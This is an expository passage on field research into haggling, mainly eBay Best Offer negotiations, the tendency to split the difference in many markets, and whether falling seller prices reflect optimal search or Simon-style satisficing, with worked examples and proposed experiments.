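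On eBay, a seller can post a price and invite offers. At the time of these studies, each side could make up to three offers and had 48 hours to answer each one. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) analysed 25 million such negotiations from 2012 and 2013. Buyers' opening offers averaged 61 percent of the list price. Sellers accepted 33 percent of these offers, countered 27 percent and declined 40 percent. When a seller declined, the buyer made another offer 37 percent of the time. Overall, 45 percent of negotiations ended in a sale.

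Several patterns fit the rational actor model. When goods were cheap, buyers more often paid the list price and sellers more often took the first offer, which is rational if haggling takes the same effort whatever is at stake. Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, put the dividing line at about 50 dollars and warn that people may bargain differently over the small sums used in most experiments. Buyers with more experience of haggling on the site paid less for used goods. Buyers who chose the slowest delivery also paid less, by about 7 percent of the product's usual price. Backus and colleagues treat slow delivery as a sign of patience, which strengthens a bargainer's position in Rubinstein's theory. But the slowest delivery is usually also the cheapest, so these buyers may have just cared more about money. The choice of delivery also explained less than a tenth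 of one percent of the variation in prices.

The final version of *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (2020) also describes gradual concessions that each side matches and negotiations that collapse only after several rounds. No existing model accounts for these patterns, but we can't conclude that the bargainers were irrational, because theorists have no general solution for bargaining in which each side's price limit is private.

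Round asking prices are a reason for caution about inferring bias, because an eager seller may sensibly use one to signal that she will settle for less. Sellers who listed goods at exact multiples of $100 got opening offers 8 to 12 percentage points lower than sellers who chose nearby prices. Psychologists had attributed this to bias and advised against round prices, but Backus and Tadelis found that the round-number sellers were also 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell and accepted a given discount more readily. Buyers also clicked on their listings more often.

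### Meeting halfway

If a seller asks for 200 dollars, the buyer offers 160 and the seller then asks for 180, the seller has split the difference between the last two offers. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, found that offers cluster at this midpoint in seven very different markets. The last column of the table compares the chance that these offers are accepted with that of other offers, after adjusting for the size of the concession.

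| Market | Offers studied | Exactly halfway | Extra chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, United States | 33,356 | 18% | 12 points |
| Injury claims against an insurer | 208,463 | 4% | 22 points |
| Spanish television game show | 714 | 14% | 15 points |
| Rickshaw rides in Jaipur | 2,986 | 19% | 6 points (not significant) |
| House sales in Colorado | 176 | 8% | 16 points (not significant) |
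| Trade tariffs, 1950–51 | 46,985 | 17% | 7 points |
| eBay | 9,789,903 | 12% | 8 points |

People were more likely to accept a halfway offer than one slightly better for them. The later article, *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), adds that halfway offers were less likely to make the other side quit.

Splitting the difference between two offers does not usually divide the gains equally. If the seller's limit is 150 dollars and the buyer's is 185, a price of 180 gives the seller a gain of 30 dollars and the buyer a gain of 5. People who always meet halfway also give the other side a reason to start with an extreme demand.

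Bargainers might offer the midpoint because it is easy to find. Keniston and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the behavior, since it doesn't explain why the other side accepts and since experienced professionals do it too. But the recipient of an offer may also follow a rule, such as settling once the other side has come halfway, which weakens the first objection. A rule that ends most haggling quickly could also suit busy professionals, even if it sometimes costs them money.

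Making halfway offers could also be an equilibrium. Keniston and colleagues construct one in which everyone makes them because anyone who offers something else appears desperate to trade. This would explain why a more generous offer can do worse. But they could equally have built an equilibrium with 60–40 splits, so the theory does not explain why so many markets settled on half. Opening offers in the equilibrium are also much closer together than in real haggling. If values run from 0 to 100 dollars and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 percent, the seller opens at about $35.50 and the buyer replies with about $32.30. More patient players start even closer together. In the eBay negotiations they studied, the average list price was $151 and the average reply was $89.

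They prefer an explanation based on fairness. When a buyer refuses to pay 100 dollars, the seller knows that the buyer may still value the good at 100, but that a buyer who valued it at more might well have accepted. When she refuses his offer of 50, he can reason about her in the same way. Both may then treat the range from 50 to 100 as the amount at stake and see 75 as an even split. This explanation combines a social preference with limited reasoning, because people draw conclusions only from the other side's refusals and ignore what the size of an offer might reveal.

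The fairness account fits the findings that people split the difference between the last two offers much more often than between earlier ones, and that they seldom meet a very low offer halfway. It explains less well why some people refuse offers that are better than half. They would have a reason to refuse if they took an unusually generous offer as a sign that the other side would concede even more, but this explanation relies on part of the equilibrium account.

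Experimenters could separate these explanations by revealing the limits partway through. Once the bargainers in the example learn that their limits are $150 and $185, someone who wants equal gains should propose $167.50, while someone who follows the halfway rule should still propose $180. If the equilibrium account is right, people who concede more than half should face tougher demands in the next round. Researchers also need to assign offers at random, because people who choose to meet halfway may differ from those who don't. The rickshaw study partly addressed this by giving some passengers a script. Drivers again seemed to favour halfway offers, but whether a scripted offer fell halfway still depended on the price the driver had just asked for.

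### Falling prices and falling aspirations

On eBay, sellers changed the list price of 26 percent of listings, and their offers typically fell during a negotiation. This pattern resembles the falling aspiration level of Simon's house seller, but a seller's offers can also fall while her limit stays the same. For example, a seller who would have accepted 150 dollars all along can ask for 200, then 180, then 165.

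Even a falling limit can be optimal. In Kuno's model, a seller's limit stays constant because the market looks the same every day. A steady cost of waiting lowers her limit from the start but gives her no reason to keep lowering it. She does have a reason if she faces a deadline or if the phone she is selling loses value each month.

Learning has the same effect. Suppose a seller thinks demand is equally likely to be strong or weak. At her price, she has a 50 percent chance of selling in any week if demand is strong and a 10 percent chance if it is weak. Her probability of strong demand should fall to 36 percent after one week without a sale and to 15 percent after three. She should then expect less from waiting and accept a lower price. A satisficer who becomes discouraged after three bad weeks would also accept a lower price, and an observer who sees only the prices could not tell the two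 sellers apart.

Secret reserve prices come closer to a seller's real limit, but economists usually interpret them by assuming that she chose optimally. Larsen and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information*, infer what a car is worth to its seller by treating her secret reserve price as her best choice. This assumption is reasonable for measuring bargaining power, but nobody can then use the result to test whether she did choose optimally.

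To test that, researchers would have to ask sellers every week what minimum price they would accept, what waiting costs them and how likely they think they are to get various prices. If a seller's minimum falls while her costs, prospects and time left to sell stay the same, she is behaving more like Simon's seller than like an optimal searcher. Dealers with many identical phones would make good subjects because they know the market well. If one phone goes unsold for a week, a maximiser should hardly change her price, but a satisficer might well lower hers.
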